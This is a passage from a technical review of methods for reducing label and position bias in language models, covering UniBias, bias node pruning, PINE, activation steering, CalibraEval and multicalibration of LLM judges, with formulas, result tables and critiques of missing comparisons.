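Zhou and colleagues tested support sets of 5 to 50 examples per class. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 examples per class, but on SST-2 even the smaller sets gave a large improvement over no correction.

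The search does not require correct labels, because it uses them only to balance the classes. About 40 unlabelled inputs per class gave results comparable to 20 labelled ones. A test with four options would need 160 unlabelled questions instead of 80 labelled ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend using unlabelled inputs for balanced datasets, where a slightly larger random sample will contain roughly equal numbers of each class.

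With an unbalanced sample, the search would count a justified difference between labels as bias, as batch calibration does, and might switch off components that help the model choose correct answers. Shuffling the options also avoids the problem here.

### Comparisons that are missing

In the experiments, UniBias outperforms three calibration methods, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with PriDe or batch calibration, both of which were available by then. PriDe would have been the natural comparison on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Batch calibration relies on almost the same balancing principle as UniBias's search, so comparing the two would have shown how much masking adds to that principle.

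A fixed offset fitted on the same 20 labelled examples per class would be an even closer comparison. It would take less computation to apply and could by itself remove any constant preference. If UniBias still performed better, that would be good evidence that changing the later layers' computation is worthwhile.

The experiments also lack a control with randomly chosen components. Models can often lose a few heads without much harm, and a search that tries several masks and keeps the most balanced result might find a useful one by chance. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a related method for social bias and compares the selected heads with several random sets from the same layers. A fair control for UniBias would put random sets through the same search, so that they had an equal chance to balance the logits.

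UniBias has had mixed results on newer models, which is another reason for caution. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three of them. It helped Llama-3.1-8B on most tasks but made Qwen3-8B less accurate on three of four judging benchmarks.

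## What editing a model's internals does to its other abilities

Masking a component removes everything it does, not just its preference for a label. UniBias therefore works well only if the biased components do little else that is useful. Studies of how models choose an answer letter give reasons to doubt this, and results from a related method show how much such an edit can reduce performance on other tasks.

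### Bias Node Pruning

Choi and colleagues also edit the model, but only at its last step. There the model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each coordinate of the vector and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Bias Node Pruning sets a few of these rows to zero:

1. Take questions from outside the test set and run each one with its options in every order.
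2. For each question, average the final vectors from the orders the model got wrong, and subtract the average from those it got right. Use only questions with between one and two right answers for every wrong one.
3. Average these differences over 32 questions to get the bias vector $b$.
4. Score each row of $W$ by its interaction with $b$, and set the $k$ highest-scoring rows to zero.

The score of row $i$ is

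$$\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} b_i W_{ij}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Reordering a question's options doesn't change its content, so the subtraction should remove most of that content. A model that favours D tends to answer wrongly when D is an incorrect option, so the difference points towards D. The difference may also include anything else that separates wrong answers from right ones, such as uncertainty.

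Choi and colleagues removed 32 rows from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 128 from Bloomz-7b1. In Llama-3, those rows hold about 4 million weights, or 0.05% of the model. The paper's introduction gives 0.002%, which seems to be a mistake. But the model computes every logit from only 4,096 coordinates, and the edit disables 32 of them for all tasks.

The method treats the final vector as an unbiased vector plus $b$. If that were exactly right, the bias would add the same amounts, $bW$, to the logits on every question, and dividing by a prior would remove it. Pruning also removes information about the question. If $b$ contributes 0.5 to a coordinate that equals 2.0 on one question and −0.3 on the next, zeroing the row for that coordinate also discards the 1.5 and −0.8 that came from the questions.

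The score also has a weakness, because it sums a row's effect over the entire vocabulary. A row that raises A and lowers B by the same amount scores zero. A row that raises all tokens equally can score highly, even though that leaves the softmax output unchanged. It is therefore unclear whether the method selects the rows most responsible for label bias. A comparison with randomly chosen rows would help answer this.

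### Adding an "I don't know" option

Pruning requires access to the model's parameters. For closed models, Choi and colleagues propose Auxiliary Option Injection, which adds "I don't know" to the list of options and then chooses the most probable of the original ones. They had found that label preferences were stronger among wrong answers, and hoped that an uncertain model would put some of its probability on the new option instead of on the label it was biased towards.

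The table shows accuracy (in percent) and CKLD, which measures how far the distribution of a model's choices departs from that of the correct answers. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

| Model and method | ARC-Challenge accuracy | CKLD | MMLU-Redux accuracy | CKLD | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, uncorrected | 52.3 | 0.494 | 41.8 | 0.589 | 65.4 | 0.095 |
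| Pruning | 56.7 | 0.302 | 43.1 | 0.501 | 66.6 | 0.074 |
| Extra option | 60.7 | 0.231 | 47.3 | 0.321 | 67.4 | 0.065 |
| Both | 65.3 | 0.124 | 48.3 | 0.288 | 68.1 | 0.049 |
| Bloomz, uncorrected | 43.9 | 0.283 | 28.0 | 0.661 | 58.5 | 0.136 |
| Pruning | 46.8 | 0.191 | 31.0 | 0.326 | 61.4 | 0.083 |
| Extra option | 48.9 | 0.147 | 29.5 | 0.456 | 64.2 | 0.060 |
| Both | 48.8 | 0.088 | 32.0 | 0.205 | 64.9 | 0.052 |
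| Mistral, uncorrected | 67.4 | 0.040 | 46.4 | 0.186 | 63.6 | 0.042 |
| Pruning | 67.2 | 0.040 | 46.4 | 0.186 | 63.7 | 0.041 |
| Extra option | 69.8 | 0.019 | 48.6 | 0.139 | 66.8 | 0.016 |
| Both | 69.5 | 0.019 | 48.6 | 0.140 | 66.8 | 0.016 |

The extra option usually helped more than pruning, although it does not change the model. Pruning barely helped Mistral, even on MMLU-Redux, where the model had a clear bias.

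Much of Llama-3's bias seems to come from the way the evaluator reads its answer. When Choi and colleagues let the uncorrected model write a reply and matched its words to the options, it scored 65.7%, 51.9% and 69.9% on the three benchmarks, slightly better than with both corrections under first-token scoring. Their first-token scoring rule may be partly responsible, because it adds the logits of "A" with and without a preceding space, which multiplies the two probabilities instead of adding them. But matching written replies to the options lowered Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 67.4% to 55.2%.

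In tests with the same matching on two closed Anthropic models, the extra option raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 36.4% to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA. The stronger Claude 3 Sonnet gained 0.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. Both models lost a fraction of a point on MMLU-Redux. Both are now old.

The wording of the extra option can greatly affect accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell to 9.7%, far below chance, when the option was "I know the answer" instead of "I don't know".

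A bias vector from one dataset also reduced bias on others. The vector from ARC-Challenge reduced Llama-3's CKLD on CommonsenseQA by 36%, compared with 22% for CommonsenseQA's own vector. This suggests that part of the bias is shared across tasks. Social bias may be less uniform. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) found no universal "bias neuron", and its pruning helped most when tailored to a particular context.

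### The cost on other tasks

Choi and colleagues tested the pruned Llama-3 on classifying the sentiment of texts and summarising news articles, neither of which involved multiple-choice questions. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order.

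| Rows removed | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 32.7 | 20.4 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 20.2 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 11.8 |
| 32 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 16.6 | 11.5 |

With 32 rows removed, the setting used in the paper's main experiments, ROUGE-1 fell by 19% and ROUGE-L by 17%. The paper calls the decline slight and argues that it matters little for a method designed for multiple-choice questions. The sentiment test is less informative because the model did poorly on it even before pruning.

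Removing only eight rows had almost no effect on these tasks, and Choi and colleagues report that it still improved multiple-choice results. An evaluator could avoid the problem by using the pruned matrix only for multiple-choice questions and the original for everything else.

### Which heads choose the letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to pick an option and then find its label. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. An attention head that raises the logit of A may be biased, or it may be carrying out this step.

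Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, picks the letter of its answer, using six MMLU subjects on which it did well. They found that 32 of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter's logit. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

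The most important heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and raise that label's logit. Other heads, called single letter heads, attend mainly to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct. Masking one of these could make the model worse at identifying the correct answer, even though they look like ideal targets for UniBias. Lieberum and colleagues point out that several single letter heads might together help to identify the correct answer, even if none could do so alone.

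Correct letter heads also depend on earlier heads. Head 18 of layer 24 carries information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it. This head has a large effect on the answer but contributes little directly to the letter's logit, so the logit lens would show little of its role.

Label and position also appear to be partly entangled in these heads. Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads could still pick the right label equally well when the information they use for this was reduced to three dimensions. These dimensions partly represent "the nth item in a list", but the representation worked only partially when random letters replaced A to D, so it seems to depend on the labels themselves as well as their order.

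*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found that the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer letters as a group generally also made one letter score higher than another. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, a single head in layer 24 produced most of that layer's effect on which letter the model chose.

The study also shows that a preference for one label at an earlier layer need not affect the final answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A fairly strongly at layer 20, even on questions it then answered correctly with another letter. When Olmo had to answer with unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, it first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. So when a component in the middle of the model looks biased, later layers may already correct for it.

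### Choosing an option before its letter

The two steps may happen at different times. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers trained to extract information from a model's internal vectors. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions and on a task that only requires copying a colour from the question.

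Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. Wong and colleagues tested whether the probe detected the option or its letter by shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place. The probe could still identify the position of the chosen option, but not its new letter. The letter became readable only near the point where the model answers.

If the steps are separate, a preference for the letter A could enter during binding, after the model has picked an option. Removing it there would leave the model's knowledge intact but could still damage binding. A preference for the first option could enter earlier, while the model is comparing the options. Wong and colleagues did not test either kind of bias, so this remains a hypothesis.

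However, they also found a simple signal at the end of each option that indicated whether the option was correct. They copied this signal between two versions of a question with different labels. In Llama, this restored 87% of the original answer's advantage in logits when they matched the options by label, but none when they matched them by content. Some information about an option therefore seems tied to its label well before the model answers.

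### How later layers compensate

Removing a biased head may change the answer less than its direct contribution suggests. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed this for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

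$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

One cause is that some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components add. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to A's logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response. Masking the head also stops the subtraction, so A's logit falls by only 0.3, although the logit lens scores the head at 1.0.

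The amount of self-repair varied widely between texts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. If the same happens with label bias, masking a head that favours A could occasionally make the model favour A more. UniBias runs the model with candidate masks before choosing one, so its search accounts for the average amount of self-repair, but not for how it varies between questions.

Normalisation also contributes, because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the scale rises by 2%, removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they caution that the figure is imprecise. Since rescaling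 multiplies all logits by the same factor, it cannot by itself change which label has the highest logit, but it can make the model's probabilities more extreme.

### Zero or the average

A researcher can disable an attention head by replacing its output with the average of that output over many inputs. This removes the information specific to the current input but keeps the constant part, which later layers may rely on. Setting the output to zero removes both and can put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

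Rushing and Nanda compared these replacements for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head mattered most. Zeroing the head enlarged the remaining logits on every token, using the average did so on 98.75% of them, and using the head's output from another text did so on 90.66%. They recommend against zeroing because it changes the size of the final vector most.

This advice is hard to apply to UniBias, because the constant part of a head's output is what the method is meant to remove. If a head adds about 1.2 to A and 0.2 to B on every question, its average output still favours A by about 1.0. A possible compromise would be to use the average after removing the part that distinguishes between the labels, which would preserve whatever else the head constantly supplies.

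### PINE: attention without a fixed order

Another approach changes how the model reads the options without removing any components. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace position bias to two features of attention in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. A token can attend only to tokens before it, so in a pair of answers, only the second can draw on the other. The model also encodes each token's position, which affects how much attention the token receives.

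Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, lets the answers attend to each other in both directions, while tokens within each answer still attend only to earlier tokens in that answer. It then assigns the answers new positions that don't depend on their original order. Whenever a token attends to the answers, PINE measures how relevant each answer is to that token, ignoring position, and places the more relevant ones closer. They prove that if every layer and head works this way, reordering the answers cannot change the output.

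The proof covers the order of whole segments of text. If a segment includes its label, changing an answer's letter creates a different segment, so a preference for the letter could remain.

The table shows accuracy in percent with and without PINE on RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets in which a judge picks the better of two answers. In the runs without PINE, the answers are in random order.

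| Judge | All pairs, ordinary | All pairs, PINE | Reasoning pairs, ordinary | Reasoning pairs, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 72.8 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 81.1 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

PINE helped most on pairs of answers to reasoning problems. Across all pairs, the gains were small, and Qwen 1.5 72B became slightly less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly trained.

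Permutation averaging came close to PINE on the full collection, with 65.9% for Llama-3 8B and 61.3% for Qwen 1.5 7B. On reasoning pairs it reached only 69.0% and 58.2%. The two methods took about the same time on pairs, since PINE took roughly twice as long as an ordinary run and averaging needs two passes. With 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as an ordinary run, though Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code.

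PINE also needs access to the model's internals, and it can have side effects. When Llama-3 70B answered questions from a set of documents, PINE raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents but lowered it by 2.0 points with 20.

### Steering activations

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses it when two pieces of evidence in a prompt disagree and the model favours whichever comes first. The method compares the average activation $\bar c$ for prompts containing both pieces with a neutral centre $\bar\mu$ that does not depend on their order. The steering direction at a given layer is

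$$u = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar c}{\max(\lVert\bar\mu - \bar c\rVert,\ \epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If $\bar c$ were $(4, 1)$ and $\bar\mu$ were $(1, 5)$, the difference would be $(-3, 4)$, with length 5, and $u$ would be $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Adding a multiple of $u$ moves the model's activations towards the neutral centre.

The method computes the direction from 20% of the data, without needing correct answers, and leaves the other 80% for testing. The paper reports improvements and cites them as evidence that the bias lies in the model's internal representation. The experiment concerns the order of evidence, so it does not show that steering would remove a preference for an option's label.

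The method removes no component, though it could still disturb other information that lies along the same direction.

Steering can also make a model look less biased by changing how often it answers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes this problem in tests of social bias, where a model may choose "unknown". First-token scoring over the option labels could hide a similar effect, because it always selects a label, even if the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

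### Does masking harm reasoning?

The experiments above provide only indirect evidence. Choi and colleagues combined their methods with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.6 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, they added the "I don't know" option, which may have hidden any harm from pruning. In the ninth, Bloomz on CommonsenseQA, pruning alone raised accuracy from 62.7% to 62.8%.

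Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of mask, which prevented the two answers in a pair from attending to each other. On reasoning pairs, it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 8B from 65.3% to 55.9% and that of Qwen 1.5 7B from 59.3% to 51.4%. This mask stops the model from comparing the answers directly as it processes them, which is a much larger change than disabling a few heads.

Masking label-biased heads could plausibly harm reasoning, but these studies do not establish that it does. The UniBias experiments measured accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks, not on longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B became less accurate as a judge under UniBias, but the mask could have damaged reasoning, binding or something else.

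The colour-copying task would be a useful first check because the question contains the answer, so a model only has to find the matching option and its letter. If accuracy on this task fell after masking, the mask would probably have damaged binding. If accuracy fell only on reasoning problems, the cause would more likely be something else.

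## CalibraEval and other ways to calibrate a model that judges answers

Running an LLM judge a second time with the two answers swapped shows whether its verdict depends on their order. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such runs to learn a correction to the judge's probabilities that should make its verdicts agree however the answers are arranged. The method needs only the first-token probabilities of the two labels, not human verdicts or access to the judge's parameters.

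Agreement is a limited goal, though, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer agrees with itself perfectly. Correcting that kind of bias requires human verdicts, which some newer methods use to adjust the judge's confidence.

### Four arrangements of one pair

When two answers trade places, both their labels and their positions normally change. Li and colleagues separate the two changes by listing every way to arrange a pair of answers X and Y:

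| Arrangement | Shown first | Shown second | What changes for answer X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A: X | B: Y | – |
| Position swap | B: Y | A: X | Position |
| Answer swap | A: Y | B: X | Label and position |
| Label swap | B: X | A: Y | Label |

CalibraEval calls the answer swap a token swap, although it also changes each answer's position. The fitting does not use the label swap, which would isolate token bias.

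Let $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the judge gives label A in the default arrangement, the position swap and the answer swap. Label A stands for answer X in the first two cases and answer Y in the third, so an unbiased judge would have $s_1 = s_0$ and $s_2 = 1 - s_0$.

### A loss that rewards agreement

CalibraEval looks for a function $g$ that turns the observed probabilities of A into corrected ones with these two properties. On an estimation set of $K$ pairs, it minimises

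$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[g(s_0^i) + g(s_2^i) - 1\right]^2 + \left[g(s_0^i) - g(s_1^i)\right]^2 - \lambda\left[g(s_0^i) - g(s_2^i)\right]^2$$

The first squared term is zero when the judge gives X the same corrected probability before and after the answer swap. The second is zero when the position swap makes no difference.

Without the term weighted by $\lambda$, a function that turned every score into 0.5 would be a perfect solution, because scores that show no preference cannot contradict each other. Subtracting the squared gap between $g(s_0)$ and $g(s_2)$ lowers the loss when the function distinguishes X from Y. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Corrected scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 then give a loss of $-0.5 \times 0.6^2 = -0.18$, lower than the loss of 0 for three scores of 0.5.

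Scores of 1, 1 and 0 lower the loss further, to −0.5. The loss keeps falling as the scores become more extreme, even after the verdicts agree, so a corrected score of 0.95 does not mean that the judge is right 95% of the time.

In this part, the gradient printed in the paper gives the effect of $g(s_2)$ the wrong sign and omits the effect of $g(s_0)$. Code that followed it would pull the scores for X and Y together instead of pushing them apart. Anyone reimplementing the method should differentiate the loss directly or check the released code.

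### A function that preserves order

Far too many functions could fit the data, so Li and colleagues consider only those that preserve order: if the judge gives A a higher probability on one pair than on another, the corrected probability must be higher too. They justify this by assuming that the judge's label preference is independent of its opinion of the answers, as PriDe also does. The algorithm then works as follows:

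1. Run the $K$ estimation pairs in three arrangements and record $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$.
2. Sort all $3K$ scores and add the endpoints 0 and 1. This gives a list $z_0 \le z_1 \le \dots \le z_M$, with $M = 3K + 1$.
3. Give each $z_k$ a parameter $d_k$ that starts at the value of $z_k$, and define

$$g(z_k) = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{d_i}}{\sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{d_i}}$$

4. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent until they hardly change.
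5. Fit a rising curve through the results, so that the function also covers scores that were not in the estimation set.

Each step up the list adds a positive amount to the numerator, so $g$ rises for any parameter values. The parameters start between 0 and 1, so the steps initially differ in size by at most a factor of 2.7, and $g$ starts close to a ranking of the scores. If a single pair has scores $s_0 = 0.70$, $s_1 = 0.68$ and $s_2 = 0.62$, the starting values of $g$ are 0.72, 0.51 and 0.30. Raising the parameter at 0.68 widens the step between 0.62 and 0.68, which moves the two scores for X closer together and further from the score for Y.

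CalibraEval's last step uses the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring values that are out of order. The fitted values are already in order, so the algorithm merges nothing and the step amounts to interpolation.

### With two options, only the threshold matters

The flexible curve $g$ affects the verdicts only by setting a threshold. If $p$ is the observed probability of A, the corrected judge chooses A when $g(p) > 1/2$. Since $g$ rises with $p$, this happens exactly when $p$ is above some fixed threshold $\tau$. Li and colleagues define a separate function for each label, but there is still a single threshold because the gap $g_A(p) - g_B(1-p)$ also rises with $p$ and so changes sign only once.

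Dividing by a label prior also preserves order, and with two labels it sets the decision threshold at the prior. PriDe and the calibration methods based on empty inputs or batches therefore differ only in how they estimate that threshold. Two corrections with the same threshold give identical verdicts, and so the same accuracy, RStd and kappa. They can differ only on measures that use the probabilities themselves, such as the intraclass correlation.

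Suppose a judge gives label A a probability of 0.70 when answer X is labelled A and 0.62 when answer Y is. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it picks A both times, so its verdicts contradict each other. With a threshold of 0.66, it picks A in the first order and B in the second, so both verdicts favour X. But if another pair scores 0.90 and 0.80, the judge still picks A in both orders. No single threshold fixes both pairs, because the second pair needs one between 0.80 and 0.90, which would make the judge pick B both times for the first.

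In general, a threshold makes a pair consistent only if it lies between the pair's two scores, so the best threshold for consistency is the one that lies between the scores of the most pairs.

PriDe averages the pairs' priors instead of searching for that point. Its formula gives a prior of 0.66 for the first pair and 0.86 for the second. The average, 0.76, lies outside both intervals, so PriDe would repair neither pair. CalibraEval could have an advantage here because it fits its function to agreement between the orders.

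### Why averaging can do better

Swap averaging, which is permutation averaging over the two orders, corrects both pairs. It gives X a probability of $(s_0 + 1 - s_2)/2$, which is above 1/2 exactly when $s_0 > s_2$. X gets 0.54 in the first pair and 0.55 in the second. In effect, each pair has its own threshold, halfway between its two scores.

This leads to a simple comparison. When a fixed threshold makes a pair consistent, the winner is the answer with the higher score under label A, which is also the winner under swap averaging. On every other pair the thresholded judge picks the same label twice, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If $F$ is the share of pairs that remain inconsistent, and $a$ is the accuracy of swap averaging on those pairs, then

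$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{averaging}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{threshold}} = F\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where accuracy counts both orders. Swap averaging is thus more accurate than any single-threshold correction, including CalibraEval, provided it beats a coin toss on the pairs that the threshold fails to repair. If 30% of pairs remain inconsistent and averaging is right on 60% of them, it gains 3 percentage points.

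### Six judges on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested six judges that are now old. They used RewardBench (2,985 pairs of answers), MT-Bench (3,355 pairs), which has human preferences between chatbot answers to 80 questions, and PreferenceBench (1,998 pairs), in which a judge applies written criteria. In each set, the first answer is better about as often as the second.

The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. Kappa measures agreement between arrangements, in percent, and RStd is in percentage points.

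| Judge | Kappa, uncorrected | Kappa, PriDe | Kappa, CalibraEval | RStd, uncorrected | RStd, PriDe | RStd, CalibraEval | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, PriDe | Accuracy, CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.14 | 37.35 | 39.16 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.55 | 23.73 | 27.61 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.72 | 30.17 | 35.66 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
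| Qwen-72B | 77.47 | 77.86 | 79.98 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 40.65 | 43.97 | 45.75 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.14 | 77.54 | 78.53 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

For gpt-3.5-turbo without correction, the paper reports an average accuracy of 74.7%, but the model's scores on the three benchmarks average 74.5%. The paper's formula for RStd divides by the number of recalls minus one. With two labels, this makes the values about 1.4 times as large as dividing by the number of recalls would.

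CalibraEval has the best average for every judge on all three measures, but the weaker judges remain far from consistent. If both answers win about equally often, two arrangements with a kappa of $\kappa$ disagree on about $(1-\kappa)/2$ of the pairs. By this rough conversion, disagreement fell from 34% to 30% of pairs for Llama-3-8B and stayed near 11% for GPT-4o. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from pairs that one shared threshold cannot correct.

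With CalibraEval, accuracy rose by 2.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen-14B, but by less than 0.1 for GPT-4o. RStd fell much more, by about half or more for the three smaller open judges. PriDe's results on multiple-choice questions had the same pattern.

The intraclass correlation improved more clearly than kappa. For GPT-4o, ICC(2,k), one of the two versions the paper reports, rose from 93.8% to 96.2%, while kappa rose by only 0.4 points. CalibraEval's loss directly rewards agreement between probabilities, so it can improve the intraclass correlation without changing any verdicts.

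### Where other corrections did better or failed

CalibraEval did not always score highest on individual benchmarks. Domain-context calibration, which estimates the prior from random words, gave Llama-3.1-8B a kappa of 23.2% on RewardBench, compared with 20.7% for CalibraEval. The gap was larger for Qwen-14B on MT-Bench. Domain-context calibration raised kappa there from 17.5% to 25.5%, while CalibraEval raised it only to 17.7% and PriDe lowered it to 13.0%.

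By the threshold argument, an order-preserving function could have reproduced domain-context calibration's verdicts on Qwen-14B exactly, if that method used one prior for all arrangements. CalibraEval's loss instead led to a threshold that gave less consistent verdicts, so minimising squared differences between scores does not necessarily make the most verdicts agree. CalibraEval's accuracy was still marginally higher, at 68.6% compared with 68.5%.

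Contextual calibration made the same judge much worse. It lowered Qwen-14B's kappa from 19.7% to −1.6% on RewardBench and from 17.5% to −5.5% on MT-Bench, so agreement was slightly worse than chance on both. Accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 65.6% to 58.2%. For the calibration, Li and colleagues replaced both answers with "N/A", and the judge's preference between these identical options evidently predicted its preference between real answers poorly.

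The CalibraEval paper also reports results from telling the judge to avoid position bias, ignore length and not favour a label. Average kappa fell for five of the six judges, including from 28.7% to 15.9% for Qwen-14B. On MT-Bench, however, the instruction raised GPT-4o's kappa from 72.4% to 74.2%, a larger gain than CalibraEval produced.

### Variants of the method

Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of agreement separately by fitting CalibraEval with only one of them in the loss. On RewardBench, gpt-3.5-turbo's kappa rose from 20.1% without correction to 26.8% with only the answer swap in the loss, 27.4% with only the position swap and 32.0% with both. Qwen-72B's kappa rose from 78.3% to 82.0% with only the answer swap, 81.3% with only the position swap and 82.8% with both.

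The answer swap requires a threshold between $s_0$ and $s_2$, and the position swap requires one that is not between $s_0$ and $s_1$. For the pair scoring 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62, any value between 0.62 and 0.68 satisfies both conditions. The position swap can therefore rule out thresholds that the answer swap alone would allow, in this case those between 0.68 and 0.70.

The method also improved consistency with four prompts and four pairs of labels (A/B, a/b, Alice/Bob and X/Y). Li and colleagues report that its results varied less between prompts than PriDe's.

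PriDe and CalibraEval both helped less when the prompt contained solved examples. As the number of examples rose from one to three, the judges became more consistent and the gains from both corrections shrank. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples introduce new biases, and they recommend calibration mainly for prompts without them. The gains may also have shrunk because the examples left less inconsistency to remove.

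### The cost of fitting

The judge runs three times on each pair in the estimation set and once on every other pair. If the estimation set is a fraction $\alpha$ of the test set, the judge runs $1 + 2\alpha$ times per pair on average. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues fitted the function on the whole test set, so the judge ran three times on every pair.

Swap averaging takes two passes per pair. By construction, it picks the same answer when the order is swapped, and by the argument above it is probably more accurate too. The experiments do not include it, so they do not show that CalibraEval is worth using when an evaluator has already run every pair in three arrangements. A baseline with the same amount of computation would average the results of those three passes.

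The choice of estimation set also affects the comparison with PriDe. PriDe normally answers its estimation questions by permutation averaging, so with the whole test as its estimation set, it would have been the same as swap averaging. Its kappa of 37% for Llama-3-8B suggests that Li and colleagues used only the division step.

CalibraEval is more practical with a small estimation set. On gpt-3.5-turbo, fitting on 10% of the test pairs achieved over 85% of the improvement from fitting on all of them, and took 1.2 passes per pair. This result also eases another concern about the main experiments, which measured consistency on the same pairs and swaps that CalibraEval had used to fit its function.

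### Biases that move with the answers

A model's preference for long answers, a certain style or text from a related model stays with the answer when its label changes, just as a preference for popular options does. Swapping the answers therefore cannot reveal this preference, and no label prior can represent it.

Length was an early target. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues modelled how a judge's preference depends on the difference in length between two answers, and then predicted its verdict as if the lengths were equal. A simplified version is

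$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = q + \beta\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in length, $\beta$ is the strength of its effect and $q$ is the preference that remains when $\ell = 0$. If a judge gives A 75%, the left side is 1.10. If length accounts for 0.80 of that, the remaining 0.30 corresponds to 57%.

A correction like this adjusts only for the attribute its designer included. It also does not show how much length should matter, since people may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete. Human verdicts can help with both problems.

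### Calibrating within groups

Calibrating a judge can mean removing its preference for a label, but it can also mean making its stated confidence match how often people agree with it. For example, if a judge is 80% confident that the first answer is better in each of 200 pairs, and people prefer that answer in 160 of them, its confidence is calibrated overall in the second sense.

Suppose a judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred in each of 200 pairs. The first answer is longer in 100 pairs, and people prefer it in 65 of them. It is shorter in the other 100, and people prefer it in 95. The judge therefore overrates long answers by 15 percentage points and underrates short ones by 15. No function of the score alone can correct this, because all 200 scores are the same.

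Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires confidence to be right within many groups at once. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's confidence that people prefer the first answer in pair $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if they do and 0 if not. For a group of pairs, let $G(X)$ be 1 for its members and 0 for all others. The judge is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if

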